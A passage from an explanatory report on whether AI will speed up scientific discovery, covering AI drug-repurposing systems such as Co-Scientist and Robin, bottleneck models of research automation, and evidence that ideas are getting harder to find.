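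AI has doubled the chance that a distant idea succeeds but raised the chance for a similar idea by only half. Even so, the firm switches from distant ideas to similar ones.

Bazzichi and colleagues ran simulations in which firms first pursue discoveries further from existing knowledge as AI does more of the research, then shift back toward closer ones. In their main simulation, the shift back begins when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Further automation still speeds up the growth of knowledge, because discoveries come so often. With other settings, the shift back begins at about 25%, and automation beyond about 70% slows the growth of knowledge. The researchers chose these settings rather than estimating them from data, so the percentages are not forecasts. If distant discoveries gave rivals no more to build on than nearby ones do, more automation would always lead firms to pursue more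 distant discoveries.

Firms in the model also combine ideas that are closer together than would be best for society, as long as a single discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, as practically every real discovery would. As in Arrow's argument, a firm ignores most of the benefit that later inventors get from its work. Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that longer protection for inventors would encourage bolder research. The argument applies much less to publicly funded researchers, who don't depend on monopoly profits. If the model is right about firms, the search for links between distant ideas may fall mostly to universities and charities.

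### What a summary leaves out

Researchers who use AI to read for them may also stop coming across useful things by accident. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model research in two stages. AI first condenses the whole stock of knowledge into a smaller amount of "refined knowledge", which people then combine into new ideas. If there is too little refined knowledge, people have little to combine, but if there is too much, they can't take it all in, which is the burden of knowledge again.

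The model expresses this with a curve:

ln f = constant + a·u − b·u²

Here f is research productivity and u is the logarithm of the amount of refined knowledge, measured against a reference level. The term with a represents the benefit of having more to combine, and the term with b represents the burden. Productivity peaks at u = a/(2b), so if a is 2 and b is 1, it peaks at u = 1.

When researchers have more than the peak amount of material, faster progress in AI reduces the load and makes them more productive. It also helps when they have very little, because it increases the amount of refined knowledge. But just below the peak is a range that Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", where researchers could still make good use of more material but faster AI progress leaves them with less, because it discards things that would have proved valuable. They give the example of runway grooves, which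 highway builders later adopted to stop cars skidding in the rain. A tool that summarised research for highway engineers might well have dropped the papers on runways as irrelevant.

The trap is less alarming than its name suggests, because long-run growth in the model depends only on how fast AI improves and on a fixed constant, so faster AI progress always means faster growth. In the trap, society needs to put more of its workers into research to get that growth. In the model, only people can have new ideas, which was easier to believe in January 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof.

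The warning about summaries does not depend on the rest of the model, though. A summary keeps what matters to the reader's own field, so it tends to leave out the ignored material that Swanson's method looks for. The same language model could write summaries or search for that material, depending on what people ask it to do.

### Old drugs for new diseases

Researchers have tested modern AI most directly on drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. The task suits AI well because papers already describe what thousands of drugs do in the body, and doctors know a good deal about which doses are safe. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems that do it, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin.

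Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. Some agents write hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament then gives each hypothesis a chess-style rating. Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, report that these ratings rose as the system spent longer on a problem and eventually passed the ratings of experts' own best guesses. But the system's own tournament produced the ratings. Experts also preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of other models in a comparison across 11 research goals, which is better evidence, though the sample is small.

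The laboratory tests are more informative. One was on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. According to the newsletter article *AI co-scientist an agent that generates research hypotheses aiding drug discovery*, Google's researchers gave experts the 30 highest-ranked proposals, the experts picked five drugs to test, and three of the five killed leukaemia cells. Gottweis and Natarajan say the drugs worked at concentrations patients could realistically receive. But these were cells in a dish, and the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to a Nature Asia press release.

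Another test was on liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. Experts chose three of the 15 top-ranked proposals to test in organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells that mimic some of what a liver does. The drugs for two of the proposals reduced scarring without harming other cells. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, a paper from Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford, describes tests of 25 drugs in such organoids. The most promising was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as blocking 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. According to the paper's abstract, that figure refers to changes in how cells package their DNA, not to a 91% reduction in scarring. None of these studies gave the drug to patients with fibrosis.

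Google DeepMind also says that only a handful of papers had linked one of the suggested drugs to liver fibrosis, and other laboratories had been studying drugs of vorinostat's class against liver scarring for years. Co-Scientist picked a neglected idea out of a very large literature, which is useful to a laboratory that can test only a few drugs. But this does not meet Swanson's requirement that nobody had made the connection before.

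The third test did not involve drugs and came closer to Swanson's idea. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They put the question to Co-Scientist, which suggested that these pieces of DNA pair up with the tails of many different viruses, and so get into many different bacteria. The researchers had already confirmed this in the laboratory. Some of them had published a paper in 2023 showing that the DNA uses virus tails to spread, so a large part of the answer was in print. The remaining step still mattered, and the test's great strength is that the researchers knew the right answer but the AI could not have read it.

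### A candidate for macular degeneration

Robin goes further than Co-Scientist by analysing experimental results and using them to revise its hypotheses. FutureHouse, the nonprofit that built Robin, combined agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. People still carry out the experiments.

The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. A layer of cells behind the retina swallows the debris shed by the eye's light detectors. Robin hypothesized that a drug that made these cells swallow more debris might slow the disease, and it listed candidates. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, worked in the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* also lists a second successful compound, KL001, and a follow-up experiment on gene activity. In that experiment, the cells made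 more ABCA1, a protein that pumps fats out of cells, which may help explain how the treatment works.

All this evidence comes from cells. A reader commenting on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* points out that the laboratory did not run the test as Robin had designed it. Robin's plan called for cells taken directly from human eyes and real debris from light-detecting cells, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and plastic beads to save time. The published study does include a check in cells taken from human retinas, according to *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026).

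The wording of the claim has also changed and is now accurate. The 2025 preprint's abstract reported "a novel treatment" for the disease, while the abstract of the *Nature* version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), reports "promising therapeutic candidates".

Some critics said that ripasudil was an obvious choice in retrospect. Other researchers had already studied drugs of its class for the wet form of macular degeneration, so trying one for the dry form was a short step. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse's Andrew White said that people could debate how obvious it was, but that what counts is whether it helps patients. The team also accepted that this was not a bold leap like AlphaGo's 37th move against a Go champion. White's answer is a good one if the question is whether AI can extract value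 from old discoveries, since an obvious idea that nobody has tested is still going to waste, but it is weaker if the question is whether AI can find distant links. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both systems' hypotheses as largely straightforward claims that one drug will work for one disease.

The success rates are also hard to interpret. Three out of five and two out of three are far higher than the one in 12 of the earlier example, but passing a test in a dish is much easier than curing a patient, and experts had already removed most of the suggestions. Nobody knows how many drugs would have passed if the experts had chosen without AI. The commenter under Blekhman's essay proposes including two or three low-ranked candidates in each round of tests, because the ranking would be worthless if they did as well as the top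 ones.

Blekhman himself objects that thinking of hypotheses is rarely the slow part of biology. This limits how much time systems like these can save, but it doesn't affect whether their suggestions are good.

### From a prediction to patients

One AI-assisted suggestion has already reached patients, and it came from an older kind of system. In February 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, searched a network of facts drawn largely from the medical literature for approved drugs that might keep the new coronavirus out of cells, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The British RECOVERY trial later tested it among 8,156 people in hospital with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 12% of the patients assigned to baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of those given only usual care.

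This is much stronger evidence than anything from Co-Scientist or Robin, because the trial was large, randomised and measured deaths. It is less clear how much credit the search deserves. Baricitinib also dampens the immune system, which BenevolentAI gave as a further reason to try it. Doctors were already testing other drugs with that effect, so they might have reached baricitinib without AI. The trial showed that the drug saves lives, but it could not show whether the predicted effect on the virus contributed.

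Baricitinib was already approved for arthritis and in production, so trials could begin within months. A newly invented molecule would have needed years of safety tests first. The time saved is the main attraction of finding new uses for known things, and it would remain even if AI only found links that specialists would eventually have found themselves.

### Using what already works

Cheap, effective drugs for high blood pressure have existed for decades, yet most people with the condition worldwide do not have it under control. Many don't know they have it, while others can't get the drugs regularly, or they stop taking them. Searching the literature wouldn't solve these problems, because the knowledge needed to treat the condition is already there. AI could help in other ways, for example by spotting untreated patients in medical records or reminding people to take their pills, but someone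 must still see those patients and pay for their treatment.

Literature-based discovery is itself a useful method that few people have taken up. Swanson's software and several successors have been free to use online for years, but Smalheiser and colleagues admit that biologists have made limited use of them. The tools take some training, and their developers mostly present them at conferences that biologists don't attend. Universities also don't teach biology students to search systematically for new hypotheses. A chatbot that answers questions in plain English removes the need for training, and may reach biologists who never hear about the specialized tools.

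## The view that slow steps in research will limit the gain

A research project has many steps, and AI may not help with all of them. Once AI has made some steps almost instant, the project can go only as fast as the remaining steps allow. Economists have used this argument to estimate how much AI will speed up research and economic growth. Their estimates range from a change that few people would notice in the next fifty years to explosive growth in incomes by about 2060. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how soon machines can do the slow steps too.

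### Why the slow steps matter most

Suppose a roast dinner takes 20 minutes of chopping and 100 minutes in the oven. A machine that chops instantly would cut the total from 120 minutes to 100, so dinner would be ready 1.2 times as fast. No improvement to the machine could speed up dinner further. Chopping and roasting are complementary tasks, meaning that more of one can't make up for too little of the other. Roasting is a bottleneck, or what some economists call a weak link, because it limits total output however fast the other steps become.

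Benjamin Jones, the economist who wrote about the burden of knowledge, said in his San Francisco Federal Reserve talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026) that a rocket with a thousand excellent parts and no engine will not fly. He added that an AI system that scores 98% on a maths test has done very well, because the test adds up right answers, but a rocket that is 98% right may still blow up. High test scores can therefore make AI look more useful for research than it is.

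### Benjamin Jones's model

Jones had already built a mathematical model of the problem. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a laboratory can make on a fixed budget, whether its goal is a faster chip or longer lives for heart patients. The laboratory has to carry out many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. The benefit from machines depends on three numbers:

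- γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines do.
- C is the machines' cost advantage at those tasks. If a dollar buys 100 times as much work from a machine as from a person, C is 100.
- θ (theta) describes how the tasks combine. The lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

If θ were 1, the tasks would combine like marks in an exam, and doing very well at one would make up for failing another. If θ is −1, they combine as a harmonic average, which stays close to the low values. For example, the ordinary average of one and a million is about 500,000, but their harmonic average is just under two. The roast dinner works this way, as do computer programs in which some parts run faster than others. As θ falls further below −1, the worst task matters more.

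The model's main equation gives the rate of progress when the laboratory divides its budget as well as it can:

rate of progress = k·D / [γ·(μ/M)^(θ/(θ−1)) + (1−γ)·(w/H)^(θ/(θ−1))]^((θ−1)/θ)

D is the budget, and k collects the factors unrelated to the choice between people and machines. A researcher earns w and produces H, so a unit of human work costs w/H. Likewise, a unit of machine work costs μ/M. The long expression in the denominator is therefore an average cost of research work.

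To find the speed-up from machines, compare this laboratory with one that has the same budget and only people. With no machines, γ is 0 and the average cost is simply w/H. Dividing the first laboratory's rate of progress by the second's cancels k and D. Since C is w/H divided by μ/M, what remains is

speed-up = [1 − γ + γ·C^(θ/(1−θ))]^((1−θ)/θ)

With θ = −1, this becomes 1/(1 − γ + γ/√C)², which gives the following speed-ups:

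| Share of tasks machines do (γ) | C = 10 | C = 100 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 10,000 |

The 4 in the top row comes from two doublings. If half the tasks become free and instant, the whole job takes half as long, as with the dinner. The laboratory can also move the money it spent on those tasks to the remaining ones, which doubles the effort on each. In his talk, Jones gave a figure of 2 for a similar case because he left out the second doubling.

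The second doubling assumes that money can speed up the remaining tasks. That is reasonable if those tasks consist of people writing code or checking results. But a laboratory can't make cells grow faster by hiring more biologists. It can run more experiments side by side, but this helps only if later experiments don't depend on the results of earlier ones. For laboratories that have to wait for cells to grow, even a fourfold speed-up may be too optimistic.

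### Doing more kinds of task

If machines do half the tasks in research with a 100-fold cost advantage, making that advantage infinite speeds up research by only 21%. Keeping the advantage at 100-fold but raising the machines' share of tasks from half to 90% makes research more than eight times as fast.

This happens because machines account for little of the cost once they are very good. With γ = 0.5 and C = 100, the laboratory spends about 91% of its budget on the tasks that people do, so even perfect machines could save only the other 9%. Giving machines more of the human tasks reduces that 91%. But the machines have to cost less than people on the new tasks, since machines that cost the same for the same work (C = 1) give no speed-up even if they do everything.

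Laboratories already use machines, so Jones also estimates the gain from today's starting point. About a third of American research spending goes on things other than labour. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI made only half of it infinitely productive, and the rest was telescopes, buildings and chemicals that stayed as they were, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

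AI would have to take over tasks from people to do much better. If θ is −1 and machines now do half of all research tasks, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of the human tasks would make research four times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, research could become up to 225 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over roughly half of the human tasks.

Amodei also predicts that AI will speed up biology about tenfold, and Jones applies the model to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the model, millions of geniuses would not produce that speed-up if people still had to do more than half of today's human research tasks. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes directing experiments, so his forecast could still fit the model, depending on how much laboratory work people would have to do under AI's direction.

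A much smaller speed-up would still matter. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

### Proofs, software and wet laboratories

The values of γ, C and θ differ between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking or computing, so Jones expects that superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments make up much of the work, and he thinks even superintelligence might speed up progress only modestly. His model would therefore lead us to expect the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, but they don't show that biology will move as fast.

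Researchers can measure γ directly in some fields. Jones's example is PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in 2025 completed 21% of the work. That figure is out of date, but the method is still useful, and a similar test for cancer research would be a better guide to the future of medicine than a score on biology questions.

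### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The model's prediction of a limited gain depends on θ being well below zero. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in all of them, and about −1 in the median field. But they estimated it from differences between the people working on a project, not between machines. A weak colleague may hold back a team in ways that a slow instrument doesn't, so the estimates are only indirect evidence about AI.

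Jones also points to tools that researchers already have. In a minute, a computer can run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, and regressions are a large part of an economist's work. Yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up nearly as much. Astronomers have enormously powerful telescopes and still don't know what dark matter is.

This evidence is suggestive, but progress in economics is hard to measure, as Jones acknowledges. Depletion might also explain the pattern, since software may have made economists much faster while the questions left to answer became much harder. Which explanation is right matters because AI could remove a bottleneck by taking over the slow step, but it could not make the remaining questions easy again.

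### From the laboratory to the economy

Bottlenecks also limit how much discoveries speed up economic growth. If chip design sped up tenfold while building and nursing improved as slowly as before, the economy would grow only a little faster. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

The growth economist Charles Jones makes weak links central to his forecast in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, even as people adopted electricity, antibiotics and computers. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks AI could raise growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

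He also estimates the gain from making some kinds of work free. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, gives one result. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and this made up half of the economy's inputs, total output would rise by 19%. The formula behind such estimates is

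new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of spending that goes on the free tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, the formula gives 1.19. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 0.5%. But these figures cover only existing work. They leave out anything that all the free thinking might discover.

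### Fifty quiet years or an explosion

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti do include discovery in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They first measured how much automation had contributed to past American growth. To find out which tasks machines had taken over, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

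Combining this with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken on no new tasks, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. This supports Benjamin Jones's point that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do the old ones.

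However, the measurement relies heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines took over tasks in the past. If the true rate was half that estimate, the evidence would show only that machines had improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, based mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, their share should have risen.

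An elasticity of 0.5 is equivalent to θ = −1, so an elasticity of 0.3 means stronger bottlenecks than in the table above. At 0.3, a laboratory with unlimited machines doing 90% of the tasks would work about 27 times as fast, instead of 100 times.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They considered two scenarios:

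| | AI continues the past pattern | The whole economy becomes like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry means that growth has become too fast for the model to describe. The model does not produce infinite income if some essential tasks always need people.

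Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2 in the idea production function, which means strong depletion of ideas. Growth can still explode in their model, because each new idea also helps machines take over work from people. So even strong depletion would not rule out explosive growth from AI.

Jones and Tonetti call the March 2026 version preliminary, and the numbers have already changed. In Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the slow scenario is almost the same, but the other one, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", is faster, with growth reaching 13% a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about the later version, dates that figure to 2040 and gives the new elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity should slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti presumably changed other settings too.

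A bigger limitation in judging how fast AI can speed up discovery is that the model doesn't treat research separately from other work. In the model, ideas are made from the same goods that the rest of the economy produces, so machines can't take over research any sooner than restaurant work. If research is easier to automate than most work, as it seems to be in mathematics, discovery could speed up much sooner than either scenario implies. Growth figures can also miss much of what discoveries are worth. For example, a cure for Alzheimer's disease might add little to measured output and still be one of the most valuable results of AI.

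### An earlier and much smaller estimate

The best-known low estimate, Acemoglu's from 2024, works out at less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points a year.

Acemoglu left out changes to science, so his estimate is not evidence about whether AI will speed up discovery, though people sometimes cite it as if it were. The estimate also relied on what researchers knew at the time about AI systems much weaker than today's.

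### If machines learn the slow tasks sooner

Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but assumes that machines will take over human tasks sooner, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain little sign of recent AI. Their paper suggests that for at least several decades people will still do some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, the elasticity would matter much less, because the remaining bottlenecks would mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

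This prediction depends on robots. Its main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer. The author assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern, but it might not. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles first finished a race across the American desert in 2005.

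But science may not need robots that are as versatile as people. A machine that handles samples in a purpose-built laboratory has a much easier job than one that rewires old houses. So research could lose many of its bottlenecks well before the rest of the economy does.

### If researchers work around the slow steps

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to another assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model, that new ideas make machines better at every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, companies can make a lot of money by improving a task that holds up all the others, so they will aim their research at it. Coey also doubts that each task must be done either by a person or by a machine, since AI might help people do the slow tasks better without replacing them.

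Benjamin Jones's model can show how much this might matter, because it keeps people's productivity at their own tasks fixed. Take the laboratory that is four times as fast because machines do half its tasks for nothing. Suppose AI also chooses experiments so well that people need only half as many for each discovery. The laboratory would then be eight times as fast, even though people do the same kinds of task and θ hasn't changed. In the four-stage model of Agrawal and colleagues, the better choice of experiments would appear as a higher chance that each test succeeds.

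Some slow steps are harder to avoid. A better-chosen drug still needs a clinical trial, although fewer trials would fail. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who found that computers transformed important parts of particle physics but that people still do a large share of the research tasks.

Coey also suggests that AI could change the idea production function. It might raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, or λ by helping them direct their efforts better. The model could also include "digital workers", whose numbers would grow with investment instead of with the human population. Coey presents these as proposals for better models and does not estimate how much faster growth would be.

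### If AI research speeds up other research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that separates research on AI software and computer chips from other research. The model has two feedback loops. In the first, better software and chips speed up research in every field, including research on software and chips. In the second, higher output pays for more computers and more research. Both loops work against the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find, and if together they are strong enough to overcome it, growth in the model keeps accelerating.

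In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language summary, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that growth would explode if AI took over just 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research. Taking over 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished more slowly. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years.

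These numbers are based on the assumption that there are no bottlenecks, so the 13% threshold is not evidence against the bottleneck argument. In Benjamin Jones's terms, θ is 0 rather than negative, and his formula for the speed-up becomes C^γ. If machines did 13% of a laboratory's tasks, a large enough cost advantage could then make research arbitrarily fast, but with θ = −1 the same machines could never make it more than about 1.3 times as fast.

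Davidson and colleagues say openly that the six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, which they consider important. They also show that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over new tasks fast enough, since each automated task is one fewer to hold up the rest. That agrees with Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. The main remaining disagreement is about how fast automation will be, which the simulation can't settle without including bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues present their results as a possibility, not a forecast, and add that an economy only just past the threshold might still take many decades to explode.

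## Would faster discovery use up the easily found ideas?

If researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, AI that speeds them up will also bring them to the harder ones sooner, so even a laboratory with no slow steps left could run short of good ideas. Economists have good evidence that progress has become more expensive, but they disagree about whether a shortage of ideas is the reason. Economic data can do little to settle the separate question of whether ideas could ever run out altogether.

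### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by comparing technologies' rate of improvement with the amount of research devoted to it.

Research effort is hard to count because laboratories pay for equipment as well as people. The economists divided total research spending by the earnings of a typical skilled worker, which in their figures for the whole economy meant a man with at least four years of college. If such a man earns $100,000, a company that spends $100 million on research has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money went to equipment.

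Their best example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35% a year, and the industry kept it up for nearly half a century. But by 2014, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

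Bloom and colleagues found declines almost everywhere they looked:

| What improved | Research productivity |
|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | fell 6.8% a year |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | fell about 5% a year |
| Number of new drugs approved | fell 3.5% a year |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | fell about 5% a year |
| Growth of individual firms | fell about 10% a year on average |
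| Productivity of the whole American economy | fell 5.1% a year since the 1930s |

The evidence from chips and crops is the strongest because transistor counts and harvests are easy to measure. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, according to a summary in Asterisk, while the research behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. The medical results depend more on how one counts research. MIT Sloan reports that since the 1970s the years of life saved by cancer research fell by a factor of 1.2 relative to the number of published studies, but by a factor of 4.8 relative to the number of clinical trials. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms studied, but this evidence is the weakest because a firm can grow or shrink for many reasons unrelated to its research.

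For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since growth slowed by less than half, so the result depends heavily on how effort is measured. Their economy-wide measure was a category of investment that consists mainly of research and development but also includes books, music and films. Films are unlikely to make factories more productive, so counting more of them as research would make research look less productive.

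Bloom and colleagues also measured progress in percentages, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, although the second step adds half a million times as many. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues criticised this way of defining ideas. Bloom and colleagues were open about it, and wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages do make sense for living standards, because an extra $1,000 a year matters much less to someone in a rich country than to someone in a poor one.

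### What a tenfold rise in effort would buy

The fall in research productivity can be turned into a forecast with a version of the idea production function:

growth rate of ideas = a·S·A^(−β)

As before, S is research effort and A is the stock of ideas. The exponent β (beta), which equals 1 − φ, measures how quickly progress gets harder as the stock grows. The equation leaves out duplicated effort by setting λ to 1.

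*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the American economy between 1930 and 2015. This fits the 5.1% annual fall in research productivity, because together the two figures imply that the stock of ideas grew by about 1.65% a year, which is plausible for American productivity. A β of 3.1 means that each time the stock doubles, the next 1% of growth requires 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as much effort. It also means that φ is −2.1, so depletion more than cancels the help that researchers get from earlier ideas.

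Now suppose AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then went on growing by 4.3% a year, its average rate since the 1930s. The equation gives this path:

| Years after the rise | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas, compared with its former path |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1.4% a year | 1.0 |
| 0 | 13.9% a year | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.1% a year | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.3% a year | 1.6 |
| 20 | 2.2% a year | 1.8 |
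| 50 | 1.5% a year | 2.0 |
| Eventually | 1.4% a year | 2.1 |

Growth rises tenfold at first, but about 85% of that increase disappears within ten years. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, leaving the stock of ideas about 2.1 times as large as it would have been, because 10^(1/3.1) is about 2.1. This would still be very valuable, since the first ten years would bring as much progress as 43 years at the old pace.

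Amodei expects biology to advance ten times as fast for 5 to 10 years. Keeping ideas growing at that pace would take much more effort over time. After ten years, the stock of ideas would be four times as large. If biology had the same β as the whole economy, each percentage point of growth would then take about 74 times as much effort as at the start. This would multiply the tenfold increase in effort needed to reach that pace initially.

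The exact value of β matters fairly little, because the data mainly show how much progress has come from extra effort, and a lower λ and a lower β have opposite effects on that. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that λ is 0.75, the same data give a β of about 2.4. A tenfold rise in effort then leaves the stock 2.05 times as large instead of 2.1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives a similar relationship from the data, with 1% more effort eventually yielding about 0.32% more ideas.

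If effort keeps growing, ideas keep growing at the growth rate of effort divided by β. Effort growing by 4.3% a year supports idea growth of 1.4% a year indefinitely. In this equation, depletion makes each improvement take more effort than the last, but it never stops improvements altogether. Van Reenen thinks technology is far from any hard limit, according to ZME Science, as long as people keep putting more resources into research.

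Without AI, people may not be able to keep increasing research effort so quickly for much longer. Effort grew quickly in the twentieth century partly because a larger share of workers became researchers, and that share can't rise above 100%. If effort eventually grew by only 1% a year, ideas would grow by about 0.3% a year with β at 3.1. The number of computers can grow much faster than the number of people. If AI doubled research effort every year, ideas would eventually grow by about 25% a year at the same β. Strong depletion is therefore a reason to use AI in research, even though it also limits what AI can do.

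*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a faster case in which AI makes effective research effort grow fivefold every year for a decade. Technology then improves about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise suggests that automation could raise research output far more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. These calculations leave out the slow steps in research. They also apply the estimate of β far beyond the data behind it. The stock of ideas grew only about fourfold over the period those data cover, and nobody knows whether ideas would keep getting harder to find in the same way over the next 50-fold increase.

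### Old ingredients and new ones

The equation treats research as a single activity, but people can look for new ideas by combining things they already know or by discovering new things to combine. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) worked out how quickly each approach runs into diminishing returns.

Jones compares ideas to recipes and existing discoveries to ingredients. Most recipes are bad. When Paul Romer pointed out in an early seminar how many combinations are possible, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. Nobody knows how good a recipe is before testing it, and people use only the best one they have found.

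The benefit of testing more recipes depends on how common extremely good ones are. Human height has a thin tail, meaning that people far above the average are extremely rare. If you measured 1,000 times as many people, the tallest would probably be only a little taller. Wealth has a thick tail, so the richest person in a group 1,000 times as large might be many times richer.

For an exponential distribution, a standard thin-tailed one, the chance that a recipe is better than x is e^(−θx), where θ (theta, unrelated to the one in Benjamin Jones's model) sets how rare good recipes are. After K tests, the best recipe so far is roughly one that had a 1 in K chance of turning up. Setting e^(−θx) equal to 1/K gives

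best recipe ≈ ln K / θ

The table compares this, with θ at 1, with a thick-tailed distribution in which the best recipe improves with the cube root of the number of tests:

| Recipes tested | Best recipe, thin tail | Best recipe, thick tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1,000 |

With the thin tail, testing 1,000 times as many recipes always adds 6.9 to the quality of the best one. The first such increase in the table doubles the best recipe's quality, and the next raises it by only half. If AI tested new combinations of the same discoveries 1,000 times as fast as people do, the first gain would be worthwhile, but getting the same gain again would take a million times the original number of tests.

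New ingredients change this because each one doubles the number of possible recipes, so ten more ingredients make 1,024 times as many. If people test every recipe, the best one improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, so 10% more ingredients make it 10% better. Steady growth in the number of ingredients then produces steady growth in productivity, despite the thin tail. Ingredients may themselves become harder to discover, and Jones allows for that with an idea production function that has its own φ.

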